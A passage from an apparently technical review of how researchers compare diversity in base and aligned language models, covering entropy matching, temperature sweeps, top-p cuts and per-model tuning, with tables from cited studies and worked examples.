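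The overshoot makes the test harder on the base model, because it means the aligned models were sampled at a higher temperature than an exact entropy match would require. When each integer is a single token, a higher temperature always brings the distribution over valid integers closer to uniform. The aligned models still did worse than the base model.

The choice of the first token is a weaker point. The aligned models received their chat templates, while the base model received a plain instruction, which it could continue in several ways before giving a number. Some of the base model's entropy may therefore reflect uncertainty about format, and the aligned models had to match that entropy too.

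### How entropy can rise while the favourite stays

A model can have more entropy than a uniform choice and still favour one number heavily. Suppose an aligned model gives "7" a probability of 0.97 and each of the other ten integers 0.00299. The remaining 0.0001 is spread over 10,000 invalid tokens, at $10^{-8}$ each. A preference this strong is realistic. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked for a random integer from 1 to 10 answered 7 in 97% of 200 calls.

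A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability before rescaling:

- "7" gets a weight of $\sqrt{0.97} = 0.985$.
- The other ten integers get $\sqrt{0.00299} = 0.0547$ each, or 0.547 together.
- The invalid tokens get $\sqrt{10^{-8}} = 0.0001$ each, or 1 together.

The weights add up to 2.532. Dividing by this total gives "7" a probability of 38.9%, the other integers a combined 21.6%, and the invalid tokens 39.5%. The invalid tokens began with one ten-thousandth of the probability and now have the largest share, because there are so many of them.

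The entropy is now 5.20 nats, more than twice the 2.40 nats ($\ln 11$) of a uniform choice among the eleven integers. But 3.64 of those nats come from the choice among invalid tokens. Among valid answers, "7" still has 64% of the probability ($0.985/1.532$).

For comparison, suppose the base model gives "7" a probability of 0.12, each of the other ten integers 0.088, and invalid tokens a negligible share. The table shows the aligned model at several temperatures. The last column is the effective number of choices among valid answers only.

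| Model and temperature | Entropy (nats) | Invalid | Share of "7" among valid answers | Effective valid choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1 | 2.39 | 0% | 12% | 10.9 |
| Aligned, 1 | 0.21 | 0.01% | 97% | 1.2 |
| Aligned, 1.5 | 1.34 | 4% | 83% | 2.4 |
| Aligned, 1.68 | about 2.4 | 12% | 76% | 3.0 |
| Aligned, 2 | 5.20 | 39.5% | 64% | 4.4 |
| Aligned, 3 | 8.81 | 90% | 41% | 7.7 |

The entropies match at a temperature of about 1.68, where the aligned model has 3 effective valid choices and the base model has almost 11. A researcher using West and Potts's temperature grid would miss this point, because the entropy is too low at 1.5 and more than double the target at 2.0. West and Potts saw this kind of overshoot.

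A top-p cut helps only partly. At a temperature of 2, a top-p of 0.95 applied after the temperature still keeps about 8,700 of the 10,000 invalid tokens. A top-p of 0.6 would remove them all and keep every integer, but "7" would still have 64% of the probability, and the entropy would drop to 1.47 nats, well below the target.

The result depends even more on which model's temperature is adjusted. Heating the aligned model to match the base model's entropy leaves a large difference between them, but cooling the base model to match the aligned model's entropy of about 0.2 nats leaves almost none. The base model reaches that entropy at a temperature of about 0.054, where it too answers "7" 97% of the time.

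This happens because, among the eleven integers, the aligned model's probabilities are exactly the base model's, sharpened by raising them to the power 18.6 and rescaling. A temperature of 18.6 would restore the base model's preferences among the integers, but more than 99% of the aligned model's outputs would be invalid at that temperature. The gap at matched entropy shows that training did more than sharpen the whole distribution, but not that it did anything to the preferences among valid answers other than sharpen them. West and Potts's entropy test has the same limit, so it doesn't establish by itself that alignment changed which integers a model prefers.

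Models vary in how they respond to temperature. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) asked six chat models for a number from 1 to 10, with 100 calls per setting. At a temperature of 2.0, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 every time when asked in English. GPT-4o-mini, asked in Chinese, gave only one answer at a temperature of 0.1 and six different answers at 2.0. In the random-draw tasks of *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, high temperatures made some models produce numbers that were valid but absurdly large, so even counting valid outputs can overstate how well a model performs at high temperature.

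### Whether tuning also changes the order of the integers

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) provides the evidence on preferences that the entropy test lacks. Instead of sampling, Ansari computed the probability of each integer from the model's token probabilities. This separates the total probability of giving a valid integer and stopping from the distribution among valid integers, whereas a sampled histogram mixes the two.

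The study compares 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models at a temperature of 1.0 without truncation. When asked for an integer from 1 to 30, the tuned model in every pair had a distribution further from uniform. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution uniform rose from 0.107 to 0.623. The entropies imply that the effective number of integers fell from about 29 to 6.5.

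Tuning also changed how the integers ranked by probability. The most likely integer for Llama-3.1-8B moved from 25 to 14. With a range of 1 to 100, the typical base model gave multiples of 10 about 92% of the probability they would have under a uniform distribution, while the typical tuned model gave them almost none. When each integer is one token, changing the temperature can't change their ranking, so sharpening alone can't explain these results.

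Some of the difference between the base and tuned models could still come from their prompts. The base models saw two worked examples, while the tuned models received a chat template with the start of the answer already filled in. Ansari did this so that both kinds of model had to give the number at the same point.

### Reinforcement learning and pass@k at equal entropy

When a model generates random integers, the ideal distribution is known and most of the uncertainty is in one token. Mathematics problems need long answers, and the useful variety is in the solution attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot, or only makes it solve the same problems more reliably.

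They sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, with the same prompt and no worked examples, and measured pass@k with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a benchmark called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on others from the same collection:

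| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The pattern does not hold on the easier MATH500, where models trained with six RL algorithms all exceeded the base model's pass@256 by 0.2 to 1.2 points.

A high pass@k can also come from lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The base model also solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

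Sharpening could explain much of this. A sharper model repeats its most likely attempt more often, which raises pass@1 if that attempt is usually right and limits the benefit of further attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore kept Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.6 and raised the temperature of its RL-trained version until the two had about the same output entropy on each benchmark. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. If these values are per-token averages in nats, as their size suggests, the effective number of choices per token rose from about 1.25 to 1.6.

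The trained model's pass@k improved slightly at the higher temperature but still fell short of the base model's. Yue and colleagues conclude that lower entropy contributes to the narrower coverage but does not fully account for it. This is a reasonable reading, because if training had only sharpened the token distributions, matching entropy would have closed the gap.

AMC23 has only 40 problems, so one problem is worth 2.5 points. The experiment also covers only one pair of models at one level of entropy, which is fairly low because a temperature of 0.6 had already sharpened the base model's output distribution. Later work disputes how the models compare at other temperatures.

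The experiment also matched token entropy, which may be the wrong kind for this purpose. With 256 attempts, the variety that matters is in the solutions and final answers. The ProRL and DAPO results show that a trained model can be more uncertain than its starting model at each token and still produce fewer distinct final answers. Two models with equal token entropy may therefore differ in the entropy of their answers. That difference could come from a real loss of some kinds of solution, but it could also come from sharpening whole answers, which no token temperature reverses. The experiment rules out simple sharpening at each token, but not sharpening of whole answers.

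### Matching a model to its training text

Both of these studies use a base model as the standard. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* instead compares base models with the text they were trained on. Its results show what can go wrong even when a researcher matches entropy to human writing, though they do not concern alignment.

In the main experiment, the researchers took short passages from Dolma, the training corpus of the open model OLMo. They gave the model the first three tokens of each passage and let it write the next two. The corpus contains only one real continuation of each passage, so they could not measure how varied the continuations of a single prompt are. They instead compared thousands of pairs of prompts and continuations, using embeddings to judge how similar the pairs are. Their measure is

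$$H(Y \mid X) = H(\text{prompts and continuations}) - H(\text{prompts})$$

where each entropy on the right comes from a matrix of similarities. Two continuations with similar embeddings add less entropy than two unrelated ones. The exponential gives the effective number of continuations that the measure can tell apart after allowing for the variety of the prompts. With 20,000 pairs, the results for OLMo-1B were:

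| Source of the continuations | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Training text | 339 |
| Model, temperature 1, no cut | 297 |
| Model, top-p of 0.9 | 287 |
| Model, greedy decoding | 219 |

Greedy decoding involves no randomness, yet its effective number here is 219, so the measure evidently also counts differences between continuations of different prompts. Matching this entropy is therefore quite different from matching token entropy.

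The researchers then searched for a temperature at which the model's entropy matched that of the training text, and found it at about 1.9. Matching token entropy would probably have given a temperature much closer to 1, since pretraining directly trains a model to reproduce next-token frequencies.

At 1.9 the model's output still differed from the training distribution on two other measures. Precision, the share of output that falls within the estimated range of the real continuations, was 0.930, compared with 1.000 for the training text. The output was also harder for a separate language model to predict, with an average $-\ln p$ of 4.938 against 4.679 for the training text. Some of the added entropy came from continuations unlike those in the corpus.

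Another proposed correction is to generate ten continuations per prompt and reweight them to raise the entropy while staying close to the original samples. For the prompt "A vibrant city in Northern America is", this lowered the share of Vancouver from 20% to 14% and raised that of Miami from 2% to 5%. In the comparison with temperature, reweighting reached a precision of 0.979 and an average $-\ln p$ of 3.713.

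The study presents both figures as improvements, but the second is harder to interpret. If the aim is to reproduce the training text, the target is 4.679. The reweighted output differs from that target by 0.97 and the heated output by 0.26, and the reweighted continuations are more predictable than real text. The experiment supports the claim that equal entropy does not imply equal distributions, but it doesn't show that reweighting comes closer to the training distribution on every measure.

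### When matching overstates or understates a loss

Matching entropy can hide a loss of diversity when the measure counts nonsense as variety. In the integer example at a temperature of 2, two outputs of the aligned model differ 84% of the time, not far below the base model's 91%. Among valid answers, two of the aligned model's answers differ only 57% of the time. Measures based on sentence embeddings could have the same problem, because incoherent texts can be far apart in meaning. Studies that raise a model's temperature therefore need to report how much of its output is still valid, and to measure diversity among the valid answers as well.

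Matching entropy can also exaggerate how much ability a model lost in training. Part of a base model's entropy may come from mistakes or from uncertainty about the format. Raising an aligned model's temperature until it reaches the same entropy causes mistakes that it did not make before, and the fall in accuracy or coverage may then look as if training removed an ability. This probably does not explain the result of Yue and colleagues, because their trained model improved slightly at a higher temperature.

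The choice of which entropy to match can also exaggerate a loss of diversity. Matching ProRL's token entropy to its starting model's would require sampling ProRL below the shared temperature, which would probably make its answers even more repetitive.

A comparison at matched entropy also applies to only one level of randomness. Yue and colleagues matched the models to a base model at temperature 0.6, while West and Potts used a base model's entropy at temperature 1.0 or more as the minimum. Neither result shows whether the gap would widen, shrink or reverse at another level.

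## Experiments that sweep the temperature

In a temperature sweep, researchers score each model's output for quality and diversity at a series of temperatures and compare the resulting curves, so they don't have to decide which temperature for one model corresponds to which for the other.

### Reading a quality-diversity curve

Each point on a quality-diversity curve shows a model's results at one temperature, with low temperatures usually at the high-quality, low-diversity end. Neither axis is temperature, so the plot is suited to comparing models that differ in sharpness. If alignment only sharpened the base model's distribution uniformly, the two curves would coincide, but the models would reach the same point at different temperatures.

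When one curve lies above another throughout, its model offers better quality at every level of diversity. But curves can also cross, as they do for these invented scores:

| Temperature | Base model: quality | Base model: diversity | Aligned model: quality | Aligned model: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.20 | 92% | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 60% | 0.40 | 88% | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 30% | 0.55 | 70% | 0.30 |
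| 2.0 | 5% | 0.70 | 20% | 0.45 |

In every row, the base model is more diverse and the aligned model has higher quality, so comparing them at the same temperature doesn't show which is preferable. At an equal quality of 70%, the aligned model is more diverse, with 0.30 against 0.20. At a diversity of 0.40, the base model has 60% quality, while the aligned model would have about 37%. The curves cross at a diversity of about 0.32, so the aligned model is preferable for users who want less diversity than that, and the base model for users who want more.

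Suppose a researcher multiplies quality by diversity into a single score and tests both models at the same temperature. The base model scores higher at 1.0, by 0.24 to 0.12, but the aligned model scores higher at 1.5, by 0.21 to 0.17. This reversal can occur even when two models have identical quality-diversity curves, if one has a sharper output distribution. If the curves cross, the ranking can still change with the quality level at which the researcher matches the models.

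### Text GANs and their hidden temperature

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) proposed the temperature sweep in *Language GANs Falling Short* to settle a dispute unrelated to alignment. Many researchers were then trying to generate text with generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a discriminator network learns to tell real data from the samples of a generator network, which learns to make them indistinguishable. Several papers reported that text GANs wrote better sentences than ordinary language models.

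Most of those papers measured only quality. One standard test used artificial data from a small fixed network, so that researchers could score a sample exactly by its average $-\ln p$ under that network. Lower is better:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Language model, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| Language model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
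| Language model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At a temperature of 1.0, the language model has the worst quality score. At 0.4, it beats every GAN with no further training. At 0.001, it gets the best score of all even though it writes practically the same sequence every time, so a quality score means little on its own.

Caccia and colleagues therefore added a measure of diversity and swept the temperature. On the artificial data, the language model's curve was better than the GANs' everywhere. They found the same on news text, where they used BLEU and Self-BLEU. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in a sample also occur in real text. Self-BLEU makes the same comparison with the model's other samples, so a high value means repetition. At a temperature of 0.8, the language model had a BLEU of 0.32 and a Self-BLEU of 0.41, better than LeakGAN on both measures (0.27 and 0.51). SeqGAN had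 a lower Self-BLEU, 0.27, but its BLEU was only 0.09. Those two scores weren't enough to rank SeqGAN against the language model, and only the full curve showed that the language model was better. Two follow-up studies by other groups also swept the temperature and reached the same conclusion.

The GANs had looked better largely because their output distributions were sharper. Caccia and colleagues tracked a generator during training and found that its entropy dropped as soon as the adversarial phase began. They describe models as able to have different "implicit" temperatures. Aligned models raise the same problem, except that the sharper distribution produces an apparent loss of diversity rather than an apparent gain in quality.

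A quality-diversity curve depends on the sampling method as well as the model. Caccia and colleagues generated many sentences and discarded those whose probability under the model fell below a threshold. At the high-quality end, this gave a somewhat better trade-off than lowering the token temperature, but it became exponentially slower as the threshold rose. A temperature sweep takes less compute, but it can understate how good a trade-off the model can achieve.

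### Diversity among outputs that are good enough

Counting only outputs that meet a quality requirement can also change the conclusion about aligned models. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task specifies the input format but not what the program should do with the input. A program counts as valid if it runs without errors and returns something on every test input, and two programs count as the same if their outputs agree on all of them. The effective semantic diversity of 32 samples is the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

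In one experiment, three Llama 3.1 models were sampled at a range of temperatures. The base model looked the most diverse on a measure based on embeddings alone, although very few of its programs were valid. Effective diversity, the share of programs that are both valid and distinct, falls at both ends of the temperature range. Suppose a model writes 32 programs at each temperature. If 30 run at a low temperature but only three differ, the score is 9%. If 16 run at a middle temperature and 14 differ, it is 44%. If only two run at a high temperature, it is at most 6%. Each model has its best temperature somewhere in between, and a shared setting can be close to one model's peak and far from another's.

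Across model families and prompt formats, post-trained models had higher effective diversity than base models, by 1.34 standard deviations, and lower embedding diversity, by 1.53. Models trained with reinforcement learning also had higher effective diversity than those trained only with SFT, by 2.49 standard deviations. The gain comes from quality. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models, but they wrote so many more valid programs that their effective diversity was still higher.

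For stories, the results are less clear. An AI judge scored each story's quality and the similarity of pairs of stories, and the effective diversity of a pair is one minus its similarity, multiplied by both quality scores. These are averages over three prompt formats, in per cent:

| Model | Quality | Dissimilarity | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 32.9 | 71.7 | 9.3 |
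| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, full recipe | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.6 | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (base) | 49.7 | 65.6 | 15.3 |
| Tülu 3 70B after SFT | 62.1 | 55.1 | 19.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B, full recipe | 90.7 | 26.0 | 18.1 |

Shypula and colleagues also report a statistically significant advantage for reinforcement learning over SFT in stories, but this is doubtful because the averages slightly favor SFT at both sizes. The Tülu 3 models score higher than their base models, while Meta's own Instruct models score lower than theirs at both 8B and 70B, with the 70B Instruct model scoring 7.5.

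The formula also counts quality twice, so a model with half the quality gets credit for only a quarter of its dissimilarity. If quality counted once, a rough calculation from these averages would put the 70B base model ahead of the full recipe by about 33 to 24. Any single score of this kind fixes the trade-off between quality and diversity. A pair of curves would let readers weigh the two for themselves, but each row here gives only one point on a curve.

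### A higher temperature or different training

Slocum and colleagues tested whether another way of preference training would leave a model with a better trade-off than ordinary DPO. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the same preference data with DPO and with Soft Preference Learning (SPL), their method for training a whole-answer temperature into the model. They then compared the SPL model with the DPO model sampled at rising token temperatures.

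In one test, the models wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The DPO model kept writing about a Dr. Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4 its stories varied more, but many contained non-words, and one broke down into fragments of code. Stories from SPL at a whole-answer temperature of 2 varied about as much, with far less garbled text.

Slocum and colleagues then plotted full curves of quality against diversity, using 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. Three measures of quality and three of diversity gave nine plots. SPL had a better curve than DPO with token temperature on all nine, and a better curve than DPO with top-p, top-k or min-p sampling on six. (Min-p drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.) So some of the damage from a high temperature comes from improbable tokens, and excluding them recovers part of the loss.

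Each point on the SPL curve requires a separate training run, so users can't adjust SPL when sampling. The experiment also has no curve for a base model, so it can't show how much diversity was lost in total under DPO. But training on the same preference data with another objective gave a better trade-off, so DPO's poor trade-off is not simply a consequence of satisfying that data.

Slocum and colleagues found another kind of crossing when they plotted accuracy on mathematics problems against the number of attempts, up to 128. On hard problems, models sampled at a higher temperature did worse than ordinary DPO with one attempt but overtook it after many. This worked only when the token temperature stayed low. At a token temperature of 1.2, DPO did badly in nearly every test, whereas SPL did reasonably well in all of them at a whole-answer temperature of 1.2. On the hardest school-level problems,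 SPL with 128 attempts outperformed ordinary DPO by 10% and temperature-scaled DPO by 4%.

### Why a higher temperature often adds no coverage

Verine and colleagues explain the shape of such curves in terms of precision (plausibility) and recall (coverage). A softmax gives every text some probability, so they count a text as covered only as far as its probability is reasonable. If $P$ is the true distribution and $Q$ the model's, recall is

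$$\beta_\lambda = \sum_x \min\left(P(x), \frac{Q(x)}{\lambda}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a text counts in full if the model gives it at least a tenth of its true probability.

They prove upper limits on precision and recall at any given temperature. Let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary and $Z$ the largest gap between any two token scores. At temperature $T$, no token can be more than $e^{Z/T}$ times as likely as another, so none can have a probability above $e^{Z/T}/V$. A text of $L$ tokens then has a probability of at most $e^{ZL/T}/V^L$, and if there are $S$ plausible texts, precision is at most $S e^{ZL/T}/V^L$. Recall has the same limit divided by $\lambda$. As $T$ grows, the exponential falls towards 1, and the limit on precision falls towards $S/V^L$, the tiny fraction of all $L$-token strings that are plausible.

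We can infer little about moderate temperatures from the limit. Verine and colleagues study these temperatures using a model with faults at two positions in the text. At the first, the model gives too little probability to some valid tokens, and raising the temperature helps. At the second, it gives a little probability to invalid tokens, and raising the temperature gives them more. In an example with invented numbers, five valid tokens at the first position share 90% of the probability and five other valid tokens share 10%. At the second position, ten valid tokens share 99% and 10,000 invalid tokens share the remaining 1%.

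| Temperature | Neglected tokens' share | Valid share at a leaky position | Valid text using a neglected token, one leaky position | The same, five leaky positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | 99% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| 1.2 | 14% | 94% | 12.9% | 9.9% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 68% | 12.8% | 2.8% |
| 2.0 | 25% | 24% | 6.0% | 0.02% |

With one leaky position, raising the temperature moderately makes the neglected texts more common. With five, the benefit almost disappears, and temperatures much above 1.2 are harmful. Real text has many positions where only a few tokens make sense. Verine and colleagues estimate that the tokens holding 90% of the probability make up, on average, 0.03% of the vocabulary in competition programming and 3.9% in stories.

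Their sweeps mostly fit this account. They tested Llama 3.1 Instruct models, and versions trained further with reinforcement learning on code, on 165 competition programming problems at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. As the temperature increased, recall rose little or not at all before it fell. The pattern was the same for stories.

For code, however, they define recall as pass@100 minus pass@1, so it can rise just because pass@1 falls. On simpler Python problems, raising the temperature of a fine-tuned OLMo-1B from 1.0 to 1.6 increased this recall from 37% to 47% but lowered pass@1 from 42% to 20%. Pass@100, the sum of the two, fell from 79% to 67%. For an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model on the same problems, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 increased pass@100 from about 48% to 56%. Whether a higher temperature increases coverage therefore depends on the starting temperature, and a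 model sampled well below 1 may gain coverage.

### Models that barely respond

Some trained models hardly react to temperature at all. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, studied this in tic-tac-toe and three variants of it, where a program can work out every optimal move. They compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on one optimal move per position, and measured the entropy of play at three temperatures:

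| Change in temperature | Entropy gained by Qwen3-8B | Entropy gained after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.727 | 0.088 |
| 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.481 | 0.059 |

Over the whole range, the fine-tuned model gained about an eighth as much. Sha and colleagues call the original model "base", but it is the released Qwen3-8B, which is already instruction-tuned. The experiment therefore shows the effect of narrow fine-tuning on an aligned model and doesn't test how alignment changes a base model.

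A weak response to temperature isn't enough to identify what kind of change training made. Temperature has little effect on any model that is nearly certain, so a model whose distribution was only sharpened, but very strongly, would respond just as weakly between 0.3 and 1.3.

Sha and colleagues also calculate how much diversity accuracy permits, which few sweeps can do. If $k$ of $n$ legal moves are optimal and a player chooses an optimal one with probability $p$, the entropy is highest when the player spreads its choices evenly within each group. In bits, this gives

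$$H_{\max} = h(p) + p\log_2 k + (1-p)\log_2(n-k)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. With three optimal moves out of seven, a player who is right 90% of the time can have 2.1 bits of entropy, or 4.3 effective moves, and a perfect player can still have 3. The fine-tuned models often fell far below this ceiling early in training, before they had become accurate. Training on all the optimal moves kept them closer to it. So much of the loss was avoidable, and better play did not require it.

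d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) found an even flatter response in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. Their problems have several correct solutions, and a program checks both whether an answer is correct and which solution it gives. Their diversity score is the chance that two correct answers are different solutions. It is 0 if the model always gives the same one and 0.5 if it splits evenly between two.

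One study trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with reinforcement learning and sampled it at six temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0, without top-p truncation. For comparison, it trained another copy with replay, which stores one example of each correct solution found and keeps training the model on all of them equally.

| Task | Ordinary training, highest diversity at any temperature | With replay, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
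| Colouring a graph | 0.021 | 0.562 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 0.016 | 0.485 |
| Choosing steps to solve an equation | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| Planning a meal from a pantry | 0.004 | 0.330 |

On a fifth task, writing small Python functions, the ordinary models gave too few correct answers to measure. The score counts only correct answers, so gibberish can't inflate it. d'Aliberti and colleagues did not sweep the temperature of the starting model, but its diversity on the pantry task was 0.91 before training, and the trained model did not come close to that at any temperature.

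This is strong evidence that ordinary temperatures don't restore the lost solutions in this small model. It is weaker evidence that the loss is more than sharpening. If a model chooses between two solutions, and a pair of sampled answers differs 2% of the time at temperature 2, the rarer solution has a probability of about 1%. At temperature 1, its probability would be about one in ten thousand. Sharpening alone could produce a preference that extreme, so a sweep that ends at 2 would look flat whether or not sharpening was the only cause.

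Larger models in the same study behaved less uniformly. With its explicit reasoning turned off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found more solutions as the temperature rose:

| Temperature | Accuracy per answer | Problems solved within eight answers | Different correct solutions in eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.1% | 65.6% | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 59.1% | 75.2% | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 57.7% | 79.8% | 1.13 |
| 2.0 | 55.9% | 79.4% | 1.15 |

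The last column includes the first solution to each problem, so part of its increase comes from solving more problems. Subtracting that part leaves 0.02 additional solutions per problem at temperature 0 and 0.35 at temperature 2.0. The gain is real, but small for problems that often have many solutions. A temperature that helps one model can also severely hurt another. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 made no clear difference for Grok 4.3, but Kimi K3's accuracy fell from 97% to 21%, and 696 of its 960 answers reached the length limit.

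### A range that stops too early

A temperature sweep can mislead if it stops before reaching the temperatures that matter. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, used language models to predict how individual people had answered the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a respondent and asked for one number. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the human answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the human answers.

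Two models that Ziaei fine-tuned on survey data with DPO had far too little spread in their predictions. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 increased the spread only from 0.50 to 0.51 for a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and from 0.62 to 0.65 for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. The spread isn't zero at a temperature of 0 because every respondent has a different prompt. The higher temperature changed only 3.7% of the Tülu model's predictions and 7.1% of the Qwen model's.

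Ziaei concludes that sampling temperature can't recover the lost spread, but notes that the study did not test temperatures above 1. This is a major gap, because undoing any sharpening from training takes a temperature above 1. The sweep does show that greedy decoding did not cause the narrow spread. The base model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a spread of 1.22, but Ziaei tested it only at a temperature of 0.

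Caccia and colleagues also stopped at a temperature of 1 for their language model. Next-token training on real text doesn't tend to make a model less random than the text, so they saw no value in adding entropy. This reasoning is sound for their model but doesn't apply to aligned models, whose training does lower entropy. Sweeping a base and an aligned model over the same range can cover most of the base model's curve but only the low-diversity end of the aligned model's. It is safer to continue each sweep until quality clearly collapses, as Slocum and colleagues did, even if the two models then have different ranges.

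### A top-p cut that stays fixed

Leaving a top-p cut in place during a sweep can hide the effect of temperature. Suppose an aligned model gives two good options probabilities of 97% and 3%. With a top-p of 0.9, the program keeps only the leading option until its probability falls below 90%, which happens at a temperature of about 1.58. A sweep from 0.5 to 1.5 would therefore show no diversity, although without the cut the second option would appear 9% of the time at 1.5.

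A base model that gives the same options 70% and 30% passes the threshold at a temperature of about 0.39, so its output varies throughout the same sweep. The researcher would see only the base model respond to temperature, even though the aligned model here is just the base model with its probabilities raised to a power of about 4.1 and renormalized.

At high temperatures, however, the cut helps keep text readable. Slocum and colleagues found that nearly all of the DPO model's responses became nonsense above a temperature of roughly 1.5 with no cut, 1.7 with a top-p of 0.9, 2.5 with a top-k of 180, and 4 with min-p. A temperature is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cut was used with it. Researchers can turn the cut off or vary it along with the temperature. D'Aliberti and colleagues turned it off in their main sweep. In a second experiment, they tried eleven combinations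 of temperature, top-p and number of samples, and diversity after ordinary training stayed low in all of them.

### Scores that reward gibberish

Many diversity scores keep rising with temperature after the text has stopped making sense. Slocum and colleagues found that the average distance between embeddings and an AI judge's rating of how much the responses disagreed both rose with temperature throughout. Another rating, of how varied the content was, fell at the highest temperatures. A researcher using only the first two measures would have concluded that a higher temperature is always better.

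Using an AI judge therefore doesn't guarantee that a diversity score reflects useful variety. Shypula and colleagues had one judge how similar programs were, and its diversity scores followed temperature closely but did not seem to reflect quality. When they measured diversity with embeddings from a code model, the 8B base model always looked more diverse than the Instruct models, although it wrote many more invalid programs. This kind of error favours whichever model breaks down at a lower temperature, often the base model, and can make alignment appear to reduce useful variety more than it does.

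Quality scores can also fail. Caccia and colleagues found that their language model had roughly the same BLEU as real news text at a temperature of about 0.95, yet its sentences made little sense. To get consistently good sentences, they had to lower the temperature until the model's BLEU-5, which uses sequences of up to five words, was twice that of real text. If the quality score doesn't penalize nonsense, a sweep will show diversity rising with almost no loss in measured quality.

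## Experiments that choose a setting for each model

A temperature sweep gives a curve for each model, but a benchmark table or a recommendation to users needs one setting. A tuned-per-model comparison uses each model's best setting. Uniform sharpening does not affect the result, because it changes only the temperature at which a model reaches its best score. A difference between the best scores therefore points to some other change, as long as the search covered a wide enough range for both models.

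The researcher still has to decide what "best" means, which data to tune on, and how many settings to try for each model. Any of these decisions can change which model performs better.

### What counts as best

The invented scores that illustrated crossing quality-diversity curves also show how much the criterion matters. Here is what a researcher would pick from the same four temperatures under four criteria:

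| Criterion | Base model: temperature, diversity | Aligned model: temperature, diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Highest quality | 0.5, 0.20 | 0.5, 0.06 |
| Most diversity with quality of at least 70% | 0.5, 0.20 | 1.5, 0.30 |
| Most diversity with quality of at least 60% | 1.0, 0.40 | 1.5, 0.30 |
| Most diversity within 10 points of the model's own best quality | 1.0, 0.40 | 1.0, 0.14 |

The aligned model is more diverse only with the 70% floor. With a 60% floor, the base model can run at a temperature of 1.0 and is again more diverse. The base model is also more diverse when the floor is set relative to each model's own best quality, but then text of 60% quality is being compared with text of 88% quality.

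Tuning for accuracy alone tends to pick settings that suppress diversity. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how often four instruction-tuned models solved individual questions at 16 to 38 temperatures, usually sampling about 1,500 answers at each. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. If the model's greedy answer was right, the success rate was highest at a temperature of 0 and fell from there. If the greedy answer was wrong, the success rate started at zero, rose to a single peak and then fell. On a benchmark where most greedy answers are right, tuning for single-attempt accuracy therefore pulls the temperature towards 0, where no model shows much diversity.

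### Best temperatures at different stages of training

In *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) tuned temperature for accuracy after combining many answers. They used majority voting on 200 competition problems from MATH, and best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers, on 100 short Python problems from MBPP. They scored the Python answers with unit tests, so a problem counted as solved if any answer passed, as in pass@k.

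Accuracy typically rose with temperature to a single peak and then declined, often with a fairly flat top. Du and colleagues therefore report the range of temperatures within two points of the peak, using 128 answers per problem. Some of their ranges for MATH are:

| Model | Training | Best range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Pretrained | 0.3–0.7 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.5–0.7 | 0.6 |
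| Mistral-7B, MATH version | Fine-tuned for the task | 0.5–1.5 | 1.0 |
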